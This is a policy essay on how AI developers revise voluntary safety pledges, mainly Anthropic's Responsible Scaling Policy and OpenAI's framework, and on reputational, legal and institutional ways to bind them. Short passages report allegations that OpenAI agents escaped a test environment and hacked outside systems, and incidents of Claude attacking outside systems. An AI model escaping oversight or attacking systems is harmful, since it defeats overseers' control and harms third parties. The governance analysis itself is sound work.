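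The timing of a change is weaker evidence of its motive than it looks. Suppose a change is equally likely to be a correction of the pledge or an escape from it, and nine in ten escapes happen in the last two months before a rule binds. If corrections are spread evenly over the two years before the rule binds, one in twelve falls in those last two months, and a change made then has about a 92% chance of being an escape. But if developers make half of their corrections in those two months, while they prepare to apply the rule, the chance falls to 64%.

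The result also depends on whether we consider version 2.2 alone. Six weeks earlier, in version 2.1, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to define the ASL-4 tests in time, and two relaxations in one spring look worse than one. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that a marked-up copy of the policy explicitly mentioned this withdrawal but the main version history did not, and that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". But Hubinger has rejected the complaint that ASL-4 was undefined, saying that the policy specified the thresholds and that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against them before releasing it. If so, Anthropic already had much of what the old promise required, and gained less by dropping it.

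Version 3.0 is harder to judge. Anthropic had named careless competitors as a possible reason for lowering its safeguards, but it said in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It therefore withdrew the promise based on a forecast. Whether the threshold was distant depends on which threshold is used and how distance is measured. Anthropic had not reached the level of AI research that would have triggered the most demanding safeguards, but its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such levels within two years, and Karnofsky thought it might be too late for a change relatively soon.

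He had also been pushing for the change since February 2025, and Thomas recalls wide internal discussion of something similar a month earlier. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic improvised an excuse when the pause became expensive. But it also means that for about a year, the public was reading a promise that influential staff were trying to withdraw. The change was still undecided during that time, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the final version only shortly before its release. Even so, people who relied on the promise would have wanted to know that staff were trying to withdraw it.

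Version 3.0 clearly changed more than the term that was about to bind, and it added Risk Reports, the Roadmap and some outside review. GovAI thinks these additions help make up for the lost pause commitment. But a developer can also hide its escape from a commitment among useful improvements, so the breadth of a rewrite is not reassuring by itself. There is also no agreed way to judge whether reports make up for losing a commitment to pause. Anthropic chose both what to withdraw and what to offer, and the people who lost the promise had no opportunity to say whether the trade was acceptable.

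In its 2025 revision, OpenAI changed its release rule shortly before the old one would have mattered, which looks like an escape. It also widened the definition of Critical cyber capabilities, but it did so long before any model met that definition, so this change does not look like one. OpenAI replaced a fixed limit on releases with a promise of better evidence that safeguards work. It did not present the main changes as responses to an event it had named beforehand. It did state in the new text how it would respond if a competitor released a dangerous system without safeguards, and it published four conditions that outsiders can use to judge a later change of that kind.

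The naming test is the easiest to pass without deserving to. If a developer could pass it just by calling its framework a living document, every revision would pass. A contingency should therefore count only if outsiders could tell whether it had occurred. A competitor's release of a dangerous model without safeguards comes fairly close to meeting that standard, but a developer's own judgment that its rules no longer suit the circumstances does not.

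## What a developer loses by revising a pledge

Outsiders who cannot veto a revision can still penalize the developer for it. In the earlier example, a developer kept its promise to pause only when R, the reputation it would lose by revising, was at least as large as the loss from pausing. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February 2026 offers the best chance so far to estimate R, because the company announced the change and people have had nine months to respond. Some people who follow AI safety closely lost trust in Anthropic. Any penalty from customers, investors and governments was too small to separate from the effects of everything else that happened to the company that year.

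### Staff and recruits

The RSP had helped Anthropic hire. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, that the company had used its commitments to attract people worried about safety. Thomas replied that the policy "definitely played some role", though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered much more. Mowshowitz collected this exchange and other staff reactions in April. Thomas defended the change and considered version 3.0 an improvement, but he felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of version 1.0. Sam Bowman, another employee, also defended the change, but said the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be.

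One resignation attracted attention later in the year, but its connection to the RSP is unclear. In September, the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. According to Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Amodei turned to the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately. Their disagreement over whether he was criticizing the company provides little evidence about the change in February.

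Resignations are a poor measure of lost trust. Habryka remarked that the senior employees who had assured him the policy was binding were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars, and people that wealthy may stay at a company they trust less than they did. Recruits are freer to choose, so a fall in the share of safety researchers who accept Anthropic's job offers would be much better evidence, but outsiders cannot see that number.

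### Customers and investors

Growth in sales cannot show that customers were indifferent to a revision. Suppose a company's quarterly sales would have doubled from $10 billion to $20 billion, but revising its pledge drives away 3% of that business. Sales still rise to $19.4 billion, and nobody reading the accounts would notice the missing $600 million.

In the same month, President Trump announced that he had ordered the whole federal government to stop using Claude, because Anthropic would not let anyone use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's stock-market prospectus warned of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. A customer who left that spring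 could therefore have been avoiding a quarrel with the government rather than reacting to the revised pledge. The dispute also improved some people's opinion of Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who thought the company had broken its promises on safety, gave it credit for standing up to the Department of War.

Some customers may even prefer looser safeguards. Amodei said in October that rivals sometimes win business by pointing to how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). A biologist notices when a model refuses a harmless question but will hardly notice that the company no longer promises to pause, since a pause would only delay the next model.

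Investors had even less reason to object, since a pause would have reduced their returns. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in February, so their reaction can't be measured by a share price. When the company went public on November 19, it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. This was the largest initial public offering ever. Anthropic had warned buyers in the prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors as a whole were clearly not put off, but we can't tell from the price what they would have paid if Anthropic had kept its promise.

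### Governments and rivals

The US government penalized Anthropic in February 2026 for refusing to drop a restriction, but it has not visibly penalized the company for withdrawing a safety pledge. The Department of War followed Trump's order by designating the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In June, days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. The department cited national security, and a model from OpenAI later faced similar restrictions, so the RSP probably does not explain the order.

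Rivals could have penalized Anthropic by keeping a stronger pledge and using it to recruit, but few were in a position to do so. By July, the expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. However, OpenAI's framework still contained its instruction to halt, which the company could have advertised to disappointed safety researchers.

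### Safety ratings before and after

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index that grades AI companies about twice a year, so the index has editions from before and after the change. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) contains the earlier grades.

| Anthropic's grade | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
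| Risk assessment | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | B− |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B− |
| Existential safety | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B− | B |
| Information sharing | A− | B+ |

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks went up after it dropped its most demanding promise. One reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the index included a recommendation to reverse it. But the framework grade covers how a company identifies, analyzes, treats and governs risks, and has no separate part for whether it keeps its promises. Reviewers praised Anthropic's detailed definitions and its plans for outside review, some of which were new in version 3.0.

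These changes are small enough to be due to chance. Seven experts, one of them new to the panel, reviewed the 2026 evidence. Not all of them graded every domain, and they chose their own weights. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a C to a B, the average rises by 0.2, which can be enough to change the published grade. But bias against Anthropic could not explain the higher grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and several panel members share its concerns.

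### The criticism of October and November 2026

The loudest criticism came eight months after the change, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode responded to Anthropic's defense of a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists nine complaints from Calvin, and only one of them is about version 3.0 of the RSP. Others include the bill itself, the company's heavy spending on automating AI research, and a letter to Congress that blamed a "misconfiguration" for incidents in which Claude had attacked outside systems.

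Amodei replied on October 21 with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but put Anthropic at a disadvantage. For example, the company had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He accepted that the company could have handled three of Calvin's points better, including the letter and the bill, but he defended the changes to the RSP as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the nine decisions had put Anthropic at a disadvantage, though he thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

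By Amodei's account, holding back one group of models for four months used up a good part of Anthropic's lead. No visible consequence of revising the RSP has been nearly as large. If the old policy had required the company to pause for a year or more, keeping the promise would have been worthwhile only if R were many times larger than it appears to have been.

On November 18, the day before the stock-market launch, scientists and technology leaders published the MisAnthropic Statement. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to the gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its attempt to build AI that improves itself. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites the broken pledge, Anthropic's retreat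 from the RSP, as supporting evidence alongside other grievances. It quotes the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that Anthropic's safety commitments "are not worth the blogs they are posted on".

This suggests that a revision can hurt a company later, by making it easier to attack when some other dispute arises. Twelve days after the statement, Eadicicco reported, Amodei announced the pause on general releases of new advanced models. If the criticism helped cause the pause, the harm to Anthropic was delayed products rather than lost sales. The timing is consistent with that, but also with Amodei's explanation that safety measures had to catch up.

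### Losses that R leaves out

Some observers did not trust the pledge even before it was revised. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever put the slightest faith in the RSP. GovAI's Williams and Freund were less troubled than others partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If everyone had believed its promise, Anthropic would therefore have lost more than the reaction in February suggests.

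Williams and Freund also point out that the pause commitment had made any later dangerous release more damaging to Anthropic, because breaking the commitment would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A Risk Report that admits the danger and justifies going ahead will draw less attention. On this view, Anthropic accepted a modest loss in February and avoided a bigger one later.

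Other developers bore part of the loss. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's promises, and the panel made a similar point in its remark about frameworks "across the board". Suppose one of five developers with published frameworks destroys trust worth 10 by revising its own. If the damage falls equally on all five, the developer that made the change loses only 2. It would go ahead whenever the revision saved it more than 2, even though the group loses 10.

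### Whether anyone checks

A developer can be penalized for breaking a promise only if somebody notices. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI the highest at 83% and Apple the lowest at 13%.

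The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But a zero meant only that the search had not found enough public evidence. A company might guard its weights well and say little about it for security reasons, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. The scores therefore measure how much compliance an outsider could confirm, which may be far less than there was. They also don't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did.

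Companies made another set of promises at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and twelve of them later published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analyzing, treating and governing risk. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more worried that the wording was too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to establish afterwards whether it had kept its word. The scores rate the promises rather than the companies' conduct, so they don't measure compliance, but the vague wording helps explain why nobody has produced a good compliance rate.

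### What happened to companies that missed climate targets

Emissions targets provide a much larger sample of voluntary corporate promises. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair, for example, promised in 2017 to cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. In 2020, the airline's financial statements left out that target and included two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

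Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020. They counted only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's direct emissions or of its emissions from purchased energy. Of these firms, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (9%) failed. The other 320 (31%) never disclosed the outcome.

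Some of those 320 firms had moved on to more ambitious targets, so not all of them were hiding a failure. But among the firms whose reported emissions let Jiang and colleagues work out the result, 63% would have missed their targets. Only 15% of the targets disappeared in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain the silence.

| | After firms announced a target | After firms failed to meet it |
|---|---|---|
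| Share price | No significant reaction | No significant reaction |
| Media sentiment | Improved | No significant change |
| Ratings by environmental agencies | Improved | No significant change overall |

Firms thus gained from making promises and lost nothing measurable by breaking them. News media covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three firms had admitted the failure in their own reports. For two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, the headline mentioned the missed target, and their shares did about 6% and 4% worse than expected over the following days. Shareholders at both firms also submitted environmental proposals the next year. These cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that publicity can hurt a firm and that it mostly reaches firms that admit their failures.

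The comparison with AI is closest for quiet changes. When Anthropic exempted more insiders from its security standard in version 2.2, or OpenAI dropped its tests on fine-tuned models without listing this as a key change, they were roughly like a firm whose target vanishes. Version 3.0 was different because Anthropic explained it publicly and major newspapers covered it. AI developers are also few and prominent, and Jiang and colleagues found that targets disappeared less often among firms whose emissions received heavy media coverage.

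Stricter rules may not solve the problem. Targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may prefer letting a target disappear to openly missing it. Laws that require safety frameworks could have the same effect if they make it risky to miss a target but easy to delete one.

The study could also have missed a modest penalty. Assuming that three-day share returns vary by about 4 percentage points for unrelated reasons, the average for 88 firms is uncertain by about 0.4 points, so the study would probably not detect a typical loss of half a percent. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, half a percent is $7.5 billion.

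### The argument that reputation already works

Amodei believes that reputation is a much stronger force than this evidence suggests. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety. His November essay explains how. Many recruits join because Anthropic is known for some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

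Amodei has watched thousands of hiring decisions and knows more about them than his critics do, but he has an obvious interest in the conclusion and gives no figures. A larger problem is that he describes a reward for adopting a practice, while the force of a pledge depends on a penalty for dropping it. Firms with climate targets were rewarded for adopting them but not penalized for dropping them. If Amodei is right about recruits, some should have turned Anthropic down after February and told it why, though they would have needed another employer that still offered what Anthropic had withdrawn.

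Promises to pause are also badly suited to this kind of competition. Amodei says a company's example influences rivals most when that company is in the lead, though he thinks it works to some extent for others. A company that paused for long could lose its lead, and with it much of that influence. In contrast, a company can run bug bounties or publish detailed safety reports without falling behind, and recruits can see these practices before they accept a job. A promise to pause is tested only when a model triggers it, which may be years after the recruits joined.

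### Telling a penalty from noise

Acceptance rates for job offers would be a good test if Anthropic released them. Suppose it makes 1,000 offers a quarter and candidates accept 80% of them. A fall of about 3.5 percentage points between two quarters would then be larger than chance would usually produce. With 50 offers a quarter to safety researchers, the people most likely to care, the fall would have to be about 16 points. Researchers would also need to compare Anthropic with its rivals over the same months, in case a change in the job market had affected them all. For sales, the fairest comparison would leave out customers with federal contracts, who also had the Pentagon dispute to consider.

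Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, investors' reaction to the next revision will be visible but easy to misread. If freedom from a pause adds 1% to the company's value and lost trust subtracts 0.4%, the shares rise by 0.6%, which hides the penalty for lost trust. That penalty would be easier to see after a revision that hardly affects the company's products, such as a cut in what it tells outside reviewers.

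Beliefs are easier to track than money. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and Mowshowitz reported in April that the probability had fallen to about zero. The price just before the announcement would show how much confidence was left to lose. The safety index could have the same reviewers grade the old and new texts side by side and give a separate mark for promises kept. Lu, Kim and Jiang's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* proposes fixed dates for announcing results and independent monitors who watch for targets that disappear. Both would work for safety frameworks too.

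A real penalty should also be larger for a revision that gives up more. If the penalty instead depends on how much publicity a revision gets, developers will do better to weaken a commitment in a footnote than to explain a change of policy. Anthropic's openness in February will then have been a mistake, and its competitors can learn from it to be less open.

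## Who could be given the power to refuse a change

Companies that quietly dropped their climate targets lost nothing measurable, so reputation alone is unlikely to make a developer keep a safety pledge that requires an expensive pause. Someone outside the developer would need a formal right to learn of a change, to hear the reasons for it, to punish a breach of the pledge in force, or to block the change. Only the right to block makes its holder a counterparty whose consent the developer needs, and legislators have mostly granted the other three.

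| Arrangement | Who learns of a change, and when | Must the developer give reasons? | Who can punish a breach? | Can an outsider block the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The public, within 30 days | Yes | The attorney general | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public, within 30 days | Yes | The attorney general | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office, within five business days | Yes | The European Commission, under the AI Act | Not directly, but there is a floor |
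| US consumer protection law | No general duty to tell anyone | No | Federal and state authorities, if a statement misled people | Only for people who relied on the old terms |
| OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general | The attorneys general, before major governance changes | Not for framework changes | The attorneys general | No, but a committee can stop a release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust, which the board consults | To the trust, in practice | Nobody outside the company | No |
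| OpenAI's contract with Microsoft | Both companies | They bargain over it | The courts | Yes, either company |

### Thirty days to explain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using over 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds, safeguards and update procedure, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. No official has to accept the justification. A developer may therefore loosen its framework and work under the looser version for up to 30 days before publishing it.

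If a developer breaches its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), or about $1 million every eight minutes.

A bigger fine for breaking the pledge would not solve the problem either. In the earlier example, a developer lost 6 by pausing and 4 in reputation by revising its pledge. The fine changes neither number, so the developer still revises. It may even revise sooner, because the fine gives it a reason to delete an awkward rule it might otherwise have ignored for a while.

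SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This covers voluntary pledges. A developer that promised to pause while secretly planning not to could be in violation, but one that meant its promise and later changed its mind probably would not be. It would be harder to judge a company whose senior staff were privately arguing for withdrawing a pledge, as some of Anthropic's were during 2025.

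Much depends on which document counts as the framework under SB 53. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic has a separate compliance document. The companies therefore treat Anthropic's RSP and the document containing OpenAI's instruction to halt as voluntary. An attorney general might disagree, since SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI has also written that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices".

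The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same 30-day rule and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act and may require developers to send it their frameworks. It might use this power to demand notice before a change, but the act gives it no express power to reject one. Developers must also file a disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model in the state. Although this requirement resembles a license, the act's list of what the statement must contain covers ownership and contact details, not safeguards.

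Illinois has enacted a law of the same general type, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that these laws let companies design their own safeguards because they know most about the technology, while the state checks their claims and gathers evidence for later rules. That is a fair reason not to give a new state office a veto, which it might use to keep a bad threshold in place for years. But checking whether a company keeps its promises achieves little if the company can change them whenever they start to constrain it.

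Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. According to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and the leaked draft bill that Anthropic defended in autumn 2026 would have partly done so. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still treated SB 53 as a working law in its first stage of implementation.

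### The European floor

In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires a signatory that updates its framework to publish or record a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, and to give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the update. The signatory must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or earlier if something like a serious incident casts doubt on it, and the reassessment must list any cases in which the company did not follow its own rules.

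The code also requires every framework to be "at least state-of-the-art". A signatory can still loosen its rules and tell the AI Office afterwards, but only down to that level, and the office could decide that a new version falls below it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission could start requesting information, demanding access to models and recalling them. Under the AI Act, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover. For a company with revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter, that is about $2 billion, or two thousand times California's limit for one violation.

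If the office defines the state of the art by what the leading developers do, they can lower the floor by loosening their frameworks together. Defining it by what is technically achievable would prevent this. Developers may also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance in some other way.

OpenAI also promises that if it finds it has not followed its framework, it will carry out a remediation plan and update the framework "as appropriate". Some lapses reveal a bad rule, but this wording would also allow OpenAI to respond to a breach by rewriting the rule, much as Anthropic extended its testing deadline after missing it.

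### Promises that people relied on

American consumer law offers some protection against changes to an old promise. In 2004, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out its customers' personal data, did so anyway, and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow it. The FTC argued that applying the new policy to data collected under the old one was unfair. The settlement required Gateway to get customers' consent before applying such a change to data it already held. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms in a similar way could be illegal.

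Gateway's customers had handed over their data relying on its promise, which gave the FTC a reliance interest to protect. The company could still offer worse terms to new customers. An engineer who joined Anthropic because of its pause commitment is in a somewhat similar position to Gateway's earlier customers, but most people who would bear the risk of a dangerous model gave the developer nothing in exchange for its pledge.

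Courts have also refused to treat a freely revisable promise as a contract. In 2009, a federal court in Texas refused to let Blockbuster enforce an arbitration clause against a customer, because the company had reserved the right to change its terms at any time. The court called the clause illusory, which is close to Hobbes's point that a person bound only to himself is not bound.

California has now used consumer law against a frontier developer. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026, and his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reported a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that Bonta sued on November 16. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties,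 and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight in its experiments, but for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. The court has yet to test these allegations.

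The complaint's cover page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over violations of other statutes. The dispute is about whether OpenAI's conduct matched its statements, not whether it could revise them.

Still, the state has asked for an injunction, which OpenAI could not change without a court's approval. Courts usually relax an injunction only after someone shows that the facts or the law have changed. A settlement can work the same way if it becomes a binding order. Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated that order. A lawsuit about past statements could therefore give a judge or an agency the power to refuse changes, which no AI statute has done.

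### OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general

OpenAI accepted limits from outsiders once before, when it needed something from them. In 2025, it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop the plan. That October, they agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments from OpenAI.

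Under these terms, the foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require additional safeguards and can stop a model's release, even if the company's rules would allow it. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

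In one respect, the committee's power is better than a veto over amendments, because it doesn't depend on the wording of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leadership could loosen the Critical threshold, or interpret it generously as it did with Astra, and the committee could still block the release. But the committee doesn't have to use this power. The power applies to releases, while much of the risk from a model like Astra arises during training and testing. Most of the foundation's directors have also sat on the company's board, though the committee's chair is not allowed to.

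These commitments are firmer than anything in a safety framework because the officials who received them had something to withhold and can still sue. One of those officials was Bonta, who brought the November lawsuit. But neither attorney general approved a particular threshold or safeguard, so OpenAI can change those without consulting either office. Attorneys general are also elected, and a successor might agree to a change the original negotiator would have refused.

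### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust vetoes over outside reviewers and certain risk reports, so the board could remove those vetoes by the same procedure it used to grant them. OpenAI would find it much harder to take away its safety committee's power to stop a release, because it promised two attorneys general that the committee would have that power.

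The trust's right to elect directors is better protected, since it comes with a special class of shares. But Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. In Mowshowitz's reading of the company's 2026 securities filing, the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through what he calls their Class F share, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust. The trust would take control only after enough founders had left. He adds that the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

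If Anthropic gave the trust a veto over changes to the RSP, the veto would restrain a chief executive acting alone or a divided board. It would do much less if the founders and employees agreed that a pause was a mistake, because they could override the trust. They would also have the most to gain from rewriting the pledge, since a pause would hurt their shares and their work.

One advantage of the founders' control is that they can ignore any outside investors who press for looser safeguards. The share structure may well protect the RSP from investors, but it does not stop the founders from weakening the RSP themselves.

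### A contract that either side could refuse to change

OpenAI cannot alter its contract with Microsoft without Microsoft's agreement, whereas readers of a safety framework have no such power to refuse a change. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive provider of cloud computing, and OpenAI has had to negotiate for more freedom. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusivity but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. In October 2025, it gave up that right too, and OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

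The October agreement also changed who would judge a threshold. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board alone would decide when the company had reached AGI, and so when Microsoft's rights ended. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached it. OpenAI stood to gain from making that claim, and Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, no longer left the decision to OpenAI alone. OpenAI still decides for itself whether it has reached the capability thresholds in its safety framework.

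However, a right to refuse protects the public only if its holder wants what the public wants. The agreement also shows that a counterparty may give such a protection away. OpenAI had presented the exclusion of AGI as one of the protections for its nonprofit mission. In October 2025, the two companies extended Microsoft's rights to include models developed after AGI, with safety guardrails, until 2032. Both gained from the wider deal, so they rewrote a term that was supposed to benefit people outside it. Contract theorists identified this weakness in agreements meant to influence a third party.

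### A veto for an independent body

Economists who work on renegotiation did not write about AI frameworks, so the numbers and the applications of their remedies here are illustrations. The simplest remedy is to require an independent body's consent for any loosening. That body must lose something by agreeing, or it will sell its consent for as little as the school caretaker did. Trustees who gain nothing from a pause are in his position, and a developer might win them over without a crude bribe, by offering future consulting work or a seat on a better board. Fixed terms, independent funding and a ban on later employment by the developer would help.

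A ban of that kind would burden a field with so few experts. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its thirteen authors had moved to Anthropic, and another to the California office that receives reports under SB 53. One of its five advisers had moved to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, but a body that needs such experts will often have to choose among past and future colleagues of people at the company it supervises.

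The developer may also replace the body. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. A body that blocked an important release could face the same pressure, although this dispute was not about a safety framework.

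Even an incorruptible body has a reason to refuse too often, because people will blame it if it approves a change that leads to disaster but will rarely notice if it refuses a sensible one. It could reduce this problem by asking for a substitute safeguard instead of refusing outright.

It would also need enough time and privacy to consider a proposal. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025), in *Mediated Renegotiation*, point out that the legal doctrine of duress already protects people's ability to take advice before signing new terms. Their mechanism requires that the party who receives an offer be able to consult a confidential channel before replying. A trust that sees a finished policy shortly before publication has no comparable opportunity.

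### Consent from several bodies

If one body might be captured, the law could require a developer to get approval from several. Suppose each body approves 30% of harmful changes and rejects 10% of sensible ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Consent needed from | Harmful changes that pass | Sensible changes that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 30% | 10% |
| Two of three bodies | 22% | 3% |
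| All three bodies | 3% | 27% |

Requiring two of three bodies to approve a change lets fewer harmful changes through and blocks fewer sensible ones than relying on a single body. Requiring all three to approve stops nearly every harmful change, but also more than a quarter of the sensible ones. Using three bodies helps less if the same company funds them all or they rely on the same test results, since they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

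Under the US Trust Indenture Act of 1939, a company generally cannot change a bondholder's right to payment without that bondholder's consent, even if all the other bondholders agree. The rule protects small investors, but it also lets a few holdouts obstruct a rescue that would help nearly everyone.

Companies have found ways around the act. Education Management Corporation, a struggling operator of for-profit colleges, proposed to transfer its assets to a new subsidiary. Bondholders who refused the deal would keep their full legal claims, but against a company with almost nothing left. In 2017, a federal appeals court allowed the plan, ruling that the act prohibited only formal changes to the payment terms. An AI developer could similarly evade a veto by reading its framework as loosely as OpenAI read its instruction to halt. Whoever holds the veto would therefore also need a say in what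 the text means.

### A delay before loosening takes effect

A delay before revisions take effect can deter them without requiring anyone's consent. Suppose that the developer's loss of 6 from pausing builds up evenly over a year, at 0.5 a month, and that it would lose 4 in reputation by revising the pledge. If the revision takes effect immediately, the developer avoids the whole loss of 6, so it revises. If the revision takes effect after six months, the developer has already lost 3 and can avoid only the other 3, so it keeps the pledge. Any delay of more than four months would be enough to deter the revision.

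The developer could still loosen the rule well before a model came near it, which is an advantage of the design because early changes are more likely to be corrections. Similarly, under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress cannot take effect until after the next House election, so members who vote for a raise have to face the voters before anyone receives it.

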